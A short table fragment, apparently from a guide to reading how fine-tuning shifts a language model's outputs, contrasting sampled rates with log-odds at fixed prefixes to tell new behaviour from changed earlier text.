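| No examples in thousands of base-model samples, then a clearly measurable rate | New behaviour, as far as that number of samples can show |
| Sampled rate changes, but log-odds at fixed prefixes do not | Training changed something earlier in the text, so the model reaches different prefixes |
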